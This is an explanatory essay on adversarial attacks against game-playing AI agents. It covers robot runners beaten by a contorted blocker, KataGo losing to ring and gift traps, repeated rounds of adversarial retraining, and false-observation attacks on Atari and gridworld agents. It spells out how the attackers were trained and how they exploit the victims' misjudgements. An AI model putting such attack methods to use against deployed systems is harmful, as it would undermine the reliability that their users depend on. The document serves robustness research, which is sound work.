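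A repair can do harm if the diagnosis is wrong. An engineer who mistook the changing tastes in Bales's fruit example for a money pump and imposed one fixed ranking would take away something the person values. Bales also notes that finding and removing a real preference cycle takes effort.

How much a repair harms a system's performance is therefore a clue to where the fault lies. If every repair that stops the losses makes the system worse at its own goal when nobody is exploiting it, the losses did not come from a money pump. But engineers can only judge by the repairs they have tried, and better training may yet achieve robustness with less harm to performance. A repair that doesn't harm performance also doesn't prove that the preferences were at fault, since Nakkiran removed a classifier's blind spot simply by stopping training early.

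## Robots and Go programs: finding where the error lies

An attacker can change the pixels that reach an image classifier, but an opponent in a game can only make legal moves, which the other player sees accurately. Some strong game-playing programs still lose to opponents that play very badly. To find the cause, researchers have hidden the opponent from the program, read the program's forecasts, edited positions it misjudged, and given it more time to search.

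### Hiding the opponent

In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) attacked simulated robots that play simple physical games. In one game, two human-shaped robots, a runner and a blocker, start face to face. The runner wins if it reaches a finish line, and otherwise the blocker wins. Each robot receives the positions of its own joints and its opponent's as numbers. Another team had already trained the runner against old versions of its opponent for at least 680 million time steps.

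Gleave and colleagues kept this runner fixed and trained a new blocker against it for only 20 million steps, rewarding it at the end of each game it won. The new blocker never stands up. It drops to the ground in a contorted pose, and the runner falls over without being touched. This blocker won 86% of its games, while an ordinary blocker won 47%.

A robot on the ground might simply be in the way. To check this, the researchers masked the blocker from the other robot by replacing the blocker's joint positions with constant values for a typical starting pose. They changed nothing else about either robot.

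| Opponent | Runner's wins when it receives the blocker's position | Runner's wins when the blocker is masked |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary blocker | 53% | 22% |
| Adversarial blocker | 14% | 99% |

Hiding an ordinary blocker's position from the runner lowers the runner's win rate by 31 percentage points, as one would expect, but hiding the adversarial blocker's position raises it by 85 points. The adversarial blocker therefore wins through what the runner observes of its body, and hardly at all by obstructing the runner.

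Free information cannot lower an ideal agent's expected utility, because the agent can always ignore it. Gleave and colleagues contrast this with their runner, which did far worse with true information than without it. The rule can fail when opponents change their strategy because they know what the agent can see, but the blocker followed the same policy in both conditions. Something must therefore be wrong with how the runner's network processes the information.

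Masking replaces a true description of the blocker with a false one, in which the blocker is standing at its starting place when it is actually lying on the ground. This doesn't correct that fault, and the runner wins only because this particular falsehood is harmless.

Hiding something can also remove a temptation rather than an error. A shopper who buys cake whenever he sees one in a shop window will buy less if someone covers the window, even if he had no false beliefs about the cake. Similarly, a runner that liked to lie down near fallen opponents would produce the same four percentages. Training gave the runner no reason to develop this preference, but the masking experiment alone can't rule it out.

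Gleave and colleagues also tested two other unfamiliar opponents, one that moved at random and one that lay limp. Both won less than 1% of the time in the blocking game and in two sumo games, so unfamiliarity alone doesn't explain the losses in those games. In a penalty shoot-out, these opponents won 30% to 50% of the time in some match-ups, so unfamiliarity may matter more there.

The researchers also recorded the activations inside the victims' networks. They fitted a statistical model to the activations from games against an ordinary opponent, then used it to measure how probable the activations in other games were. Activations were least probable against the adversary. But they were only slightly more probable against the random opponent, which almost never won the blocking game. In one sumo game, some ordinary opponents produced activations as improbable as those produced by the random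 opponent. Unusual activations therefore do not reliably predict whether a victim is about to lose.

Masking involves the same kind of trade-off as robust image classification, because the blocker's position is useful evidence in ordinary games but harmful under attack. If a designer knew what share of opponents were adversarial blockers but could not tell in advance which ones, it would be better to mask every opponent once that share exceeded 31/(31 + 85), or about 27%.

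### Reading the forecast

The masking experiment doesn't record what the runner expected. KataGo, the Go program, estimates its chance of winning as it plays, so one can compare those estimates with the results.

Go players take turns placing black and white stones on the points of a 19-by-19 grid. Neighbouring stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. When the opponent fills the last liberty, the group comes off the board. The game normally ends when both players pass, and the player who controls more of the board wins. In these experiments White received 6.5 extra points for moving second, and the half point ruled out draws.

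KataGo's network has a policy head, which proposes moves, and a value head, which estimates the chance of winning from a position. Before each move, the program searches through positions that could follow. Each visit adds one position to the search, and for each possible move the program averages the value head's estimates over the searched positions that follow it. These estimates therefore help determine which move the program plays, just as the estimated probability of a stop sign determined whether the car braked.

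Wang and colleagues started their adversary with random weights and trained it in games against frozen copies of KataGo, using only the adversary's own moves as training data. When the adversary searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It first played weak early versions of KataGo. Once it won often enough, it moved on to a stronger version or to one that searched more, up to 131,072 visits per move.

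An earlier adversary took less computing power to train, only 0.13% of what had gone into KataGo. It led KataGo, playing without search, to pass when passing lost the game. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost 247 times. After its last move, KataGo always estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5%, and on average it predicted a win by 134.5 points. In fact it was one move away from losing by an average of 86 points. A neural network could predict these results, since the adversary's own value head estimated its chance of winning at 98.6%, very close to the true rate of 98.8%.

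Wang and colleagues then stopped KataGo from passing early and repeated the training, and the new adversary learned the ring attack. It places a small group that looks doomed, and KataGo surrounds the group with stones that link up into a ring. The adversary then surrounds the ring from outside and fills its liberties. It won 973 of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, a setting at which KataGo plays well above the best human players.

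When KataGo loses this way, it typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game. The estimate then collapses, often just one move before the capture. If a 99% forecast were accurate, KataGo would lose about 10 games in 1,000, so bad luck can't explain 973 losses.

Wang and colleagues describe one game in which KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning rose above 90% before move 10. Until the adversary's move 189, KataGo could have saved its ring with moves that someone who had played for only a few months might have found. After that the ring was lost, but the game went on for another 109 moves. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the team's summary of its work, reports that KataGo stays confident even many moves after its loss has become irreversible. Before the loss is irreversible, a high forecast might just be too optimistic about KataGo's own next moves, but afterwards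 KataGo cannot rescue the ring if the opponent plays correctly.

The adversary's scores depend heavily on this one capture, because it gives up much of the board to set the trap and has little else if the trap fails. *Cyclic attack*, the team's collection of game records, lists eight games against KataGo at ten million visits. The adversary won six by between 89.5 and 167.5 points, and lost the other two by 127.5 and 282.5.

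KataGo's value head learned from games that KataGo played against itself, so its 99% forecast is strictly an estimate of who would win if KataGo played both sides from that position. If KataGo fails to detect that the ring is in danger, it may also fail to attack the ring when playing the other side. The estimate could then be right for self-play but wrong for the game in progress.

One could check this by having KataGo finish the game many times, playing both sides. If the owner of the ring won 99% of these games, the value head would be accurate about self-play, and the mistake would be treating this opponent like another KataGo. If the owner of the ring usually lost, the value head would be wrong about self-play too. The second error is likely just before the capture, when a single legal move removes the whole ring and KataGo would probably find it by searching. Both errors are false beliefs,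 the first about the opponent and the second about the position.

The adversary had access to KataGo's network, but the attack works without it. A Go expert on the team learned the ring attack by studying the adversary's games. Without help from a computer, the expert won 14 of 15 games against the strongest KataGo program then available on a public server, and won even after giving it nine free stones at the start. The expert needed to know that KataGo misjudges rings, which is the kind of advantage the information test looks for.

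### Editing the position

To find out which feature of the board causes a forecast to fail, Wang and colleagues made pairs of nearly identical positions. In one pair, based on a real game, changing the colour of a single stone breaks the ring. The group is doomed on both boards, the best next moves are the same, and the score differs by at most one point, but many versions of KataGo evaluate the two boards very differently.

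David Wu, who created KataGo, found the same in many other positions. The misjudgement disappears when someone breaks the ring, even if the stones inside remain surrounded. The stakes are the same for both players as before, so they can't explain the change in the forecast.

Wang and colleagues also compared the network's activations on paired boards. In layer 26, two or three of the 256 channels changed across the whole board when the ring was broken. The same channels differed between the original network and a version trained on ring positions. As a control, the researchers edited a board whose ring was already broken, and these channels showed no unusual change. The researchers don't claim that the channels cause the mistake, since it may begin in earlier layers. Altering the channels directly and checking whether the forecast improved would be a stronger test.

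Editing has limits as a diagnostic method. Someone must first guess which feature matters, and a single stone in Go can affect several features at once. The researchers chose the pairs by hand to keep the other features fixed, and examined only a few in detail.

Wu offers a hypothesis about why rings are special. KataGo uses a convolutional network, in which each layer passes information only between neighbouring points on the board. Such a network could count a group's liberties by having each stone add its own liberties to the number arriving from one side and pass the total to the other.

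Suppose a group of 20 stones has five liberties, and consider one stone in the group that has none of its own. If the stones form a line, each liberty lies on one side of this stone, so the network counts it once. If they form a ring, messages about each liberty can reach the stone from both sides and can keep going round.

| Shape | Arriving from one side | Arriving from the other | Network's count | True number |
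|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 3 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Ring, after 20 steps | 5 | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| Ring, after 40 steps | 10 | 10 | 20 | 5 |

An opponent can capture a group with five liberties in five moves, but a group with 20 is in no immediate danger. To avoid the mistake, the network would have to keep track of which liberties it had already counted. Wu thinks training did little to teach the network this, because he estimates that large, vulnerable rings occur naturally in fewer than one in 1,000 games.

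Wu was more than 70% confident in the general explanation, but said he was proposing the counting method "without explicit evidence or confirmation". Wang and colleagues note that KataGo's network already receives liberty counts from an ordinary algorithm. A simple miscount of the current board is therefore unlikely, though the network might still overestimate the liberties that a ring will have several moves later.

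Later experiments count against the idea that convolution alone causes the error. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* reports on a Go program built with a vision transformer, which can pass information between distant parts of the board in a single layer. An adversary adapted to this program won 78% of its games at 65,536 visits, again by capturing rings. The program also misjudged a ring on a board of only 11 by 11 points. The other half of Wu's explanation, that rings are too rare in training, could apply to both programs, because both learned by playing against themselves.

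KataGo receives the position of every stone, and nobody tampers with this information as an attacker tampers with a photograph, so better sensors would not prevent its mistake. The mistake could still be either a perceptual error or a forecast error. If the network has the wrong number of liberties for the ring, it has a false belief about the present board. If it has the right number but doesn't predict that the ring will be captured, its false belief is about the future. KataGo's 99% forecast of a win could result from either error.

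### Changing the rule that matters

The gift attack is a clearer case of forecast error. It won 91% of games against a version of KataGo that had already trained on ring positions and was using 512 visits. The adversary sets up a position in which KataGo connects a stone to one of its own that the adversary can capture. The adversary captures both stones, and KataGo then needs to capture one stone in return.

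Go has a rule against recreating an earlier whole-board position, because otherwise a game could go on forever. KataGo therefore cannot take the stone back, since that would restore the board to its state before the gift. As a result, a group of the adversary's stones that had seemed dead survives, which is disastrous for KataGo. The gift would not have helped KataGo even if the rule had allowed the recapture, and a human player would not offer it.

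The rule against repetition has several versions, so one can change the rule without moving any stones and see whether KataGo's forecast changes. In these positions the choice of rule decides the result, but the forecast stays the same. The ring experiment showed the opposite failure, because the forecast changed when the correct judgement did not.

In ordinary games, similar shapes are often harmless because players place the stones in a different order. The network may have learned that the shape is safe and then treated it as safe in a rare case where it isn't. KataGo has an input that marks moves forbidden by the rule, but when KataGo offers the gift, the forbidden recapture is still two moves away.

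KataGo gives up stones in the gift attack because it wrongly predicts what will follow, like the trader who paid for a copper bar painted to look like gold. From the moves alone, one might conclude instead that KataGo places no value on its stones. More search helps against the gift attack more than against the strongest ring attacks, because KataGo has to look only two or three moves ahead to find the problem.

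### Giving the program more time to search

Extra search is a useful form of the correction test because it leaves the network and its goal unchanged. The program just examines more continuations before it moves. If its preferences caused the losses, a more accurate forecast should not stop them.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 50 | 82% |
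| 10,000,000 | 50 | 72% |

The adversary won less often when KataGo searched more. The drop from 82% to 72% is a difference of only five games and could be chance, but the drop from 97.3% is too large to be chance. The adversary still won most games at ten million visits, where KataGo can take more than an hour per move on a good home computer.

Win rates alone don't show that KataGo judged rings better. The adversary predicts KataGo's moves with a model that ignores search, so its predictions may become less accurate as KataGo searches more. KataGo might also form fewer rings for a reason unrelated to how well it judges them. Wang and colleagues compare this to a person who hates mushrooms and so is unlikely to eat a poisonous one, even if they are bad at telling mushrooms apart.

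Something like this may have protected a very early version of KataGo. It began to lose less often to one stage of the attack, although it didn't seem to judge the positions any better. The expert who examined the games thought it played many unnecessary defensive moves, some of which happened to save its stones. A tester looking only at the win rate might have concluded that the weaker program understood the danger.

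To separate judgement from habit, the researchers took ten lost games and found the last position in each from which KataGo could still have won. They then varied how much KataGo searched in those positions. Some moves neither saved the game nor lost it immediately, and the table lists these as inconclusive.

| Visits | Correct move | Inconclusive | Losing move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
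| 5,000 | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| 50,000 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| 100,000 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 250,000 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| 500,000 | 8 | 1 | 1 |

KataGo chose a correct move in eight of the ten positions once it had searched enough. Its aim did not change, so this is good evidence that a false forecast caused the original mistakes. The sample is small because an expert had to analyse each position by hand.

In five positions from games that KataGo had lost at one million visits, it still chose a losing move when the researchers gave it one billion. This is harder to interpret than a mistake that more search corrects, but it doesn't point to a fault in KataGo's preferences. Search uses the same value head to evaluate most of the positions it reaches, so it can repeat the original error many times. It also spends most of its visits on moves that the network already rates highly, and may give too few to the one that saves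 the ring.

The adversary also learned to set up captures further in advance. Wang and colleagues compared 25 of its wins against a low-search KataGo with 25 wins against KataGo at ten million visits. The average number of moves between KataGo's last chance to prevent the capture and the capture itself rose from 6.4 to 8.4. If each player had five plausible moves at every turn, two more moves would multiply the number of sequences by 25. KataGo would need far more search to find the capture in time, even though its evaluation of rings had not changed.

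### Why a loop of results is not a loop of preferences

A preference cycle needs at least three options. A game of Go without draws has only two outcomes for each player, so a program's preferences between them cannot form a cycle, whether it prefers winning or losing. If KataGo preferred to lose, it would forecast its defeats correctly and play towards them, like the car that counted passing a stop sign as a gain, but it forecasts victory instead.

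KataGo's search also gives some weight to the number of points, so strictly it distinguishes more than two outcomes. But it assigns each outcome a numerical value, so its preferences among them can't form a cycle. Different parts of the program also can't give conflicting answers about who won a finished game, because the search takes that result directly from the rules. Only their estimates of unfinished games can differ.

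Those estimates can be inconsistent over time. In one game, KataGo's forecast swung between near-certain victory and likely defeat within about 25 moves. A bookmaker who could predict the swings could profit from them, but this would exploit KataGo's probabilities, not its preferences.

In theory, an agent could also rank chances of winning in a circle, preferring 60% to 50%, 50% to 40% and 40% to 60%. The two-outcome argument doesn't exclude this, because these options are gambles rather than outcomes. But KataGo's search doesn't do this, because it favours moves with a higher estimated value.

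The loop of results between the adversary, KataGo and human players did not depend on anyone having circular preferences, and neither does a loop of four from the masking experiment:

- The adversarial blocker beats the ordinary runner in 86% of games.
- The ordinary runner beats the ordinary blocker in 53%.
- The ordinary blocker beats the runner that can't see it in 78%.
- The runner that can't see its opponent beats the adversarial blocker in 99%.

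The two runners have the same network and differ only in the information they receive. Wang and colleagues look for such loops as a sign that an adversary is exploiting a specific weakness, because a player that was simply stronger than KataGo would also beat amateurs.

A spectator who backs the likelier winner in each of the four matches doesn't have circular preferences either, because a bet on the ordinary runner against the ordinary blocker is a different option from a bet on the same runner against the adversarial blocker. If the spectator had to choose one runner to face both blockers equally often, the masked runner would be the better choice, since it would win 60.5% of its games and the ordinary runner would win 33.5%. A trader couldn't use the loop of results to pump money from someone who chose the masked runner for that reason.

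## Retraining the agent while its goal stays the same

Unlike giving KataGo more time to search, retraining changes its network. The goal can stay the same, because the training program still rewards only winning. If KataGo loses because it misjudges rings, practice with rings should reduce the losses without any change to the reward.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues, in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, tested three repairs of this kind. The test has three steps:

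1. Keep the reward for winning, and change only the practice games or the design of the network.
2. Play the repaired program against the attacker that beat the old one.
3. Freeze the repaired program and train an attacker against it.

A program could pass step 2 by learning the habits of one opponent, so step 3 is the harder test. As in the original attack, the attackers could query the network but not read its weights.

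### Practice games that start with a ring

In December 2022, Wu set 0.08% of KataGo's practice games to start from hand-written ring positions. He added more positions as online players found other rings that fooled the program, and the share grew to a few tenths of a percent. Nearly all the other games were ordinary self-play.

The repair worked well against the original attacker. Wang, Gleave and colleagues' *Early adversarial training* (2023) reports that the May 2023 network beat that attacker in 94.1% of 2,000 games without search. But after more training against this network, the attacker won 47% of 400 games at 4,096 visits. It had moved the ring from the corner of the board to the middle of one side.

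The same thing happened twice more. By December 2023 KataGo had practised with rings for a year, and a further-trained attacker still won 65% of games at 4,096 visits. In February 2024 Wu added positions from this attack and from the gift attack to the practice games. The ring attacker's win rate at 4,096 visits fell from 65% to 3% against the May 2024 network, and the gift attacker's at 512 visits fell from 91% to 0%. But another attacker, trained afterwards, made larger rings and won 75% of games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536.

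The repairs made the weakness harder to exploit. The December 2023 attacker built almost the same shape inside every ring, and the researchers suspect that only a narrow range of attacks still worked. According to Tseng and colleagues' *Positional adversarial training* (2024), the team's Go expert needed more than 20 attempts to copy this attack by hand. The attack with the larger ring took only three attempts against the same network, even though KataGo was searching eight times as many positions.

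### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Wu's repair depended on people to find the troublesome positions, while the second repair automated the search. Starting from the original KataGo and the original attacker, the researchers trained the defender against the latest attacker, then trained the attacker against the new defender, and repeated this for nine rounds. The defender played 18% of its practice games against the attacker and the rest against itself to preserve its ordinary strength.

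The nine rounds of defence took 282 GPU-days, compared with 5,114 for the nine rounds of attack. One GPU-day is a day's work for one graphics processor of a standard type. Each defender soon won more than 95% of its games at 256 visits against the attacker it was training on, and it usually beat the earlier attackers too. But no defender was trained against the ninth attacker, which won 59% of its games against the final defender at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536.

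The researchers also trained a fresh attacker against the final defender. They started from an early version of the original attacker that had not yet discovered the ring attack, and gave it no access to the defenders from earlier rounds. The new attacker won 81% of games at 512 visits, again by capturing a ring. It leaves many of its own stones open to capture and then threatens to split the ring. The defender could save the ring by capturing some of those stones, but it closes the gap instead. This removes a liberty the ring needed, and the attacker captures the whole ring on the next move.

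This fresh attacker took 1,401 GPU-days to train, less than 5% of the defender's training compute. But most of the defender's compute went into KataGo's original training. The repair, including the attackers it used, took about 6,600 GPU-days, and the fresh attacker's training took about a fifth of that. More search also helped the defender a lot. The fresh attacker won only 4% of games when the defender used 4,096 visits, and a second fresh attacker's win rate fell from 91% at 512 visits to 5% at 4,096. The nine rounds therefore gave some protection against new attackers, although the ninth attacker's results at 65,536 visits show that the weakness remained.

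### A different kind of network

The third repair replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, to test Wu's idea that convolution causes KataGo to miscount rings. The new program learned only from games against itself, with no ring positions added. It reached the level of top professionals at 32,768 visits. Tseng and colleagues' *Vision transformer* (2024) reports that it won two of three games against professionals at a higher setting.

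The original attacker, with no further training, beat the transformer in 2.5% of games at 512 visits. Further training turned it into the attacker that won 78%. The adapted attacker also easily beat a convolutional network trained the same way as the transformer for comparison, so it was not exploiting a peculiarity of transformers.

Both programs became more vulnerable to the original attacker as they grew stronger during this training on ordinary Go. An agent's beliefs may therefore still be at fault even if retraining it on more of the usual data brings no improvement.

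The table shows the results for attackers that trained against the repaired program. The compute figure for each attacker or defender includes the training of the earlier versions it was built from.

| Defender | Defender's visits | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's compute as share of defender's |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
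| KataGo, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds, ninth attacker | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| Nine rounds, ninth attacker | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Nine rounds, fresh attacker | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Nine rounds, fresh attacker | 4,096 | 4% | 5% |
| Transformer | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

Training the attacker had taken far more compute in total than training the transformer, because the transformer was a small project. The extra training against the transformer took 409 GPU-days, while training the transformer took 563.

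A network that alternates convolutional and transformer layers did better on a narrower test. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) built it in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* and trained it and a purely convolutional network on the same million human games. They then had each network play the original attacker from 24 openings that already contained a ring. The convolutional network lost 70% of these games and the mixed one lost 24%. No attacker trained against the mixed network, so the result applies only to step 2.

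### KataGo in 2025 and 2026

Wu has kept adding positions. In an undated interview, Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, he says that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong. He still calls the research problem unsolved, because there will always be some unusual combination of a large ring and other features that the network gets wrong.

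KataGo's *Extra Networks* mentions continuing work on blind spots through 2025. KataGo began using a new, larger network for self-play in April 2026, and by August the analysis service AI Sensei had switched to a transformer-based KataGo network. These networks are stronger at ordinary Go, but that is little evidence that they handle rings better. KataGo's ratings come from games between its own networks, which are unlikely to use this trap against each other. The project's announcements include no games against newly trained attackers, so the experiments of 2023 and 2024 are still the best evidence on step 3.

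### What a repair under the same reward supports

Training rewarded winning throughout, and changing the practice games was enough to cut one attacker's win rate from 65% to 3%. We would expect this if KataGo had a false belief about those positions. If the reward had given KataGo the wrong goal, more practice under that reward should not have helped.

The new attackers won with different rings, while the repair held for the old ones. Each repair corrected KataGo's beliefs about certain rings and left its beliefs about other rings mostly unchanged, so the new attackers' success is not evidence against the false-belief explanation. There is no obvious reason why a fault in KataGo's preferences would depend on where the ring lies or on the shape of the stones inside it.

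The differences between these rings hardly matter to a person. A player can counter most of the ring attacks by capturing the stones inside before the opponent captures the ring, and can counter the fresh attacker by not filling the ring's own last liberty. Wu says that people often understand the idea after a few examples, while a network seems to need examples of most of the variations. The number of variations grows quickly with the number of ways rings can differ. If rings differed in only six ways, such as size and number of liberties, with four possibilities for each, there would be 4<sup>6</sup> = 4,096 kinds.

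This inference has a gap, however, because keeping the reward fixed doesn't keep the agent's preferences fixed. Training can give an agent a preference that the reward didn't call for, and more training under the same reward can remove it. Suppose the robot runner really did like to lie down near fallen opponents. Training against such opponents, with a reward only for winning, would remove that preference and stop the losses without correcting any false belief. A successful repair therefore shows only that the reward did not need to change. For KataGo, other evidence closes most of the gap, since its search takes the results of finished games from the rules and its forecasts of victory were wrong.

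### Correcting a belief or avoiding a shape

An agent may also stop losing because it has learned to stay away from a shape that it still misjudges. If the attacker can win only by capturing a ring, then

share of games lost = share of games with a ring × share of those games lost

One program might form a ring in every game and lose 3% of the time. Another might form a ring in only 3% of games and lose every one of those. Both would beat the attacker 97% of the time, but the second would lose more often once an opponent found another way to get it to form rings.

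Wu's practice games begin with the ring already on the board, so the network can't improve its results by never forming one. In the nine rounds, the defender played whole games against the attacker and could have learned either to avoid forming a ring or to play better once it had one, which makes its win rates harder to interpret. Ju and colleagues' openings measure the second factor in the formula directly.

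A program's forecasts on fixed positions can show which of the two lessons it learned, provided that some of the rings are doomed and others are safe. The table uses invented numbers to show how three retrained programs might estimate the ring owner's chance of winning in positions where the ring decides the game.

| What the program learned | Ring is doomed | Ring is safe |
|---|---|---|
| To judge rings correctly | 5% | 95% |
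| To avoid making rings | 95% | 95% |
| To treat every ring as lost | 5% | 5% |

The test should include safe rings as well as doomed ones, because the third program would get full marks on doomed rings alone. Safe rings do occur in Go, such as the two-headed dragon, a loop of stones that looks dead by the usual rules of thumb but can't be captured. The positions should also be new to the program, which may have memorised the ones it practised on. Some should leave time to save the ring, because a program that recognises a loss only one move before it happens can't prevent it.

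Wu's report that KataGo now evaluates most of the old positions correctly is therefore better evidence of corrected beliefs than any win rate, at least for rings like those in its training. The measurements by Ju and colleagues are less encouraging than their win rates. They had each network predict who would own each point at the end of the game, on a scale from −1 to 1, and averaged the squared errors on ring positions. A network that predicted 0 everywhere, favoring neither player, would score 1. The convolutional network scored 2.58, so its predictions were confidently wrong. The mixed network scored 1.07, a large improvement but on average no better than predicting 0 everywhere.

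Single moves can be ambiguous in the same way. In one of the expert's wins against the December 2023 network, KataGo used move 142 to make its ring safer when it could have claimed points elsewhere. It then let the expert surround and capture the ring. Move 142 could have come from a partly corrected belief or from a defensive habit that training had rewarded. Only KataGo's forecasts before and after the move could help decide between these explanations.

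### Why the same repair says less about image classifiers

Adversarial training of an image classifier also adds troublesome cases, but it changes the objective from the average loss to the worst-case loss. If the classifier then resists attacks, it may have learned that a cue is easy to forge. Or its estimate of the cue's reliability may be unchanged, and it may rely on the cue less because the new objective penalizes the worst case, like the car that braked at the altered sign only because engineers had raised the penalty. Successful adversarial training is therefore weaker evidence that a false belief caused the original mistakes.

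The Go repairs still trained the agent to do well on average and changed only which games went into that average. This can still favour some opponents over others, since nearly one in five of the defender's practice games in the nine rounds was against an attacker. But Tseng and colleagues point out that in Go, playing well in ordinary games doesn't fundamentally conflict with playing well under attack. A perfect player would never lose a winning position to either kind of opponent. In practice, the defender did become weaker in ordinary play over the nine rounds, and the original KataGo beat the final version in 66% of games when both used 4,096 visits. However, the networks that practised with Wu's ring positions continued to get stronger.

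The closest match among the image experiments is the "robustified" training set of Ilyas and colleagues, because they trained on it with the ordinary average loss. That repair was also only partial, since it helped against weak attacks but hardly at all against stronger ones. The worst-case objective still had an indirect influence, because they used an adversarially trained network to choose which features stayed in the pictures.

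## Where the comparison with classifiers fails for agents that act over time

An image classifier gives one answer about one picture, and its answer has no effect on the next picture. A program that plays a game or controls a robot makes a series of choices, each of which affects the situations it faces later. This changes what counts as a mistake, and it means some losses may be caused by neither a false belief nor incoherent preferences.

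### A move has no correct label

To measure a classifier's robust accuracy, a tester needs a correct label for every picture and a limit on how far an attacker may change it. A Go move comes with neither. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* notes that it isn't obvious what robustness means for a Go program, and works with three definitions:

- Human robustness: nobody can make the program commit a game-losing blunder that a human would not commit.
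- Training-compute robustness: an attacker needs a lot of computing power to train an opponent that beats the program.
- Inference-compute robustness: the program can overcome its weaknesses efficiently by searching more during the game.

The closest thing to a label is the value of a move, which is the total reward an agent can expect if it makes that move and then follows its policy, its usual way of choosing moves. A move is a mistake if another move has a higher value. But a move's value depends on what happens later, including the agent's own later moves.

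Suppose an agent can choose between a move that leads to a certain draw and a risky move that wins if it plays the rest of the game accurately and loses if it doesn't. If a win scores 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, the risky move has an expected score of 2q − 1, where q is the chance that the agent plays accurately. That is 0.8 when q is 0.9, and −0.4 when q is 0.3. An opponent trained against this agent can lower q by steering the game towards positions that the agent misjudges, so the risky move can be better than the draw against one opponent and worse against another. An agent that makes the risky move and loses may have judged the position correctly but overestimated how accurately it would play afterwards.

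Attackers can also go wrong by treating an agent's moves like a classifier's labels. Early attacks on game-playing agents copied attacks on classifiers and tried to push the agent off its preferred move at every step. In *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Qiaoben, Ying and colleagues (2021) use a small grid to show that this doesn't always do the most harm. One square of the grid gives a reward of 1 and another gives a penalty of −1. The best and worst routes pass through the same square, and both leave it by moving right. An attacker who forces a different move there keeps the agent away from the reward, but also from the penalty.

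Their own attack has two stages. They train a policy that seeks the lowest possible reward, then falsify the victim's observations so that the victim imitates this policy. When the victim would already make the same move as this policy, the attacker has no reason to interfere. Counting the moves an attack changes, as one counts a classifier's flipped labels, could therefore rank a weak attack above a strong one.

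### The victim helps to build the losing position

An attacker can give a classifier any image within the perturbation limit, but a Go opponent doesn't fully control the position, because KataGo plays half of the moves. KataGo places the ring of stones that the opponent later captures.

This makes the correction test harder to run. With an altered photograph, the tester can compare the classifier's answer with its answer for the original. A lost game has no unaltered version, so the tester has to choose a move to correct, and correcting an early one may lead to a different game in which no ring appears. That is why Wang and colleagues looked for the last position in each game from which KataGo could still have won.

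Errors also add up over a series of choices. A classifier that gave the right answer on 99% of attacked pictures would be far better than any in the comparison of robust models. But suppose an agent makes 500 decisions, an attack has a 1% chance of success at each, and a single wrong decision is fatal. The agent's chance of avoiding a fatal error is 0.99<sup>500</sup>, or about 0.7%. A low success rate for attempts to exploit a single decision is therefore weak evidence that the agent is safe over a whole task.

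### When the observations themselves are false

Some attackers change only what the agent sees, not the world itself, which is the closest case to an altered photograph. Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, were the first to attack trained agents this way, using four Atari games. Each agent chose its moves based on the last four screens, shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels, for a total of 28,224 inputs, each between 0 and 1. In many cases, changing each input by at most 0.001 cut the agent's score by half or more. Saving the screens as ordinary image files would erase changes this small, so the attacker would need access to the numbers inside the program.

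Huang and colleagues also tried changing a few pixels by a large amount. In Pong, the best attack of this kind drew a fake ball below the real one, and the agent missed the real ball. The agent still had the same goal but was wrong about where the ball was.

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen et al., 2020) formalizes this setting as a state-adversarial Markov decision process. Each true state s has a perturbation set B(s), which contains the states the attacker may show the agent in place of s.

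1. The attacker sees the true state s and shows the agent a state ŝ from B(s).
2. The agent chooses an action a, knowing only ŝ.
3. The agent earns a reward R, and the world moves to a new state s′ with probability p(s′ | s, a). This depends on the true state and the action, but not on ŝ.

A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Let π(a | ŝ) be the probability that the agent chooses a when it sees ŝ. If the agent has no memory, the total reward V(s) it can expect under the strongest attack satisfies

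V(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σ<sub>a</sub> π(a | ŝ) × Σ<sub>s′</sub> p(s′ | s, a) × [R + γV(s′)]

An attack on a classifier has no equivalent of the last term, γV(s′). Because of this term, an attacker targeting an agent picks the false observation with the worst overall consequences, even if the action it causes looks harmless at the time.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the model with a game of three states and two actions.

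| True state | Action 1 | Action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | earns 0, stays in state 1 | earns 1, goes to state 2 |
| 2 | earns 1, goes to state 3 | earns 0, stays in state 2 |
| 3 | earns 1, goes to state 2 | earns 0, goes to state 1 |

With a discount factor γ of 0.99, a reward of 1 at every step forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. The attacker may make any state look like any other to the agent. The table compares four ways of playing.

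| Way of playing | Total without an attack | Total under the strongest attack |
|---|---|---|
| Take the earning action for the state shown | 100 | 0 |
| Toss a coin at every step | 50 | 50 |
| Always take action 1 | 0 from state 1, otherwise 100 | the same |
| Take action 2 twice, then always action 1 | 98 to 99 | the same |

The agent that trusts its observations gets no reward, because the attacker can always show it a state that leads it to choose the wrong action. The agent that tosses a coin can't be misled, because it ignores its observations. In an ordinary decision process, some fixed rule from states to actions is always at least as good as tossing coins. When an attacker can change what the agent observes, no fixed rule does as well as tossing a coin from every starting state.

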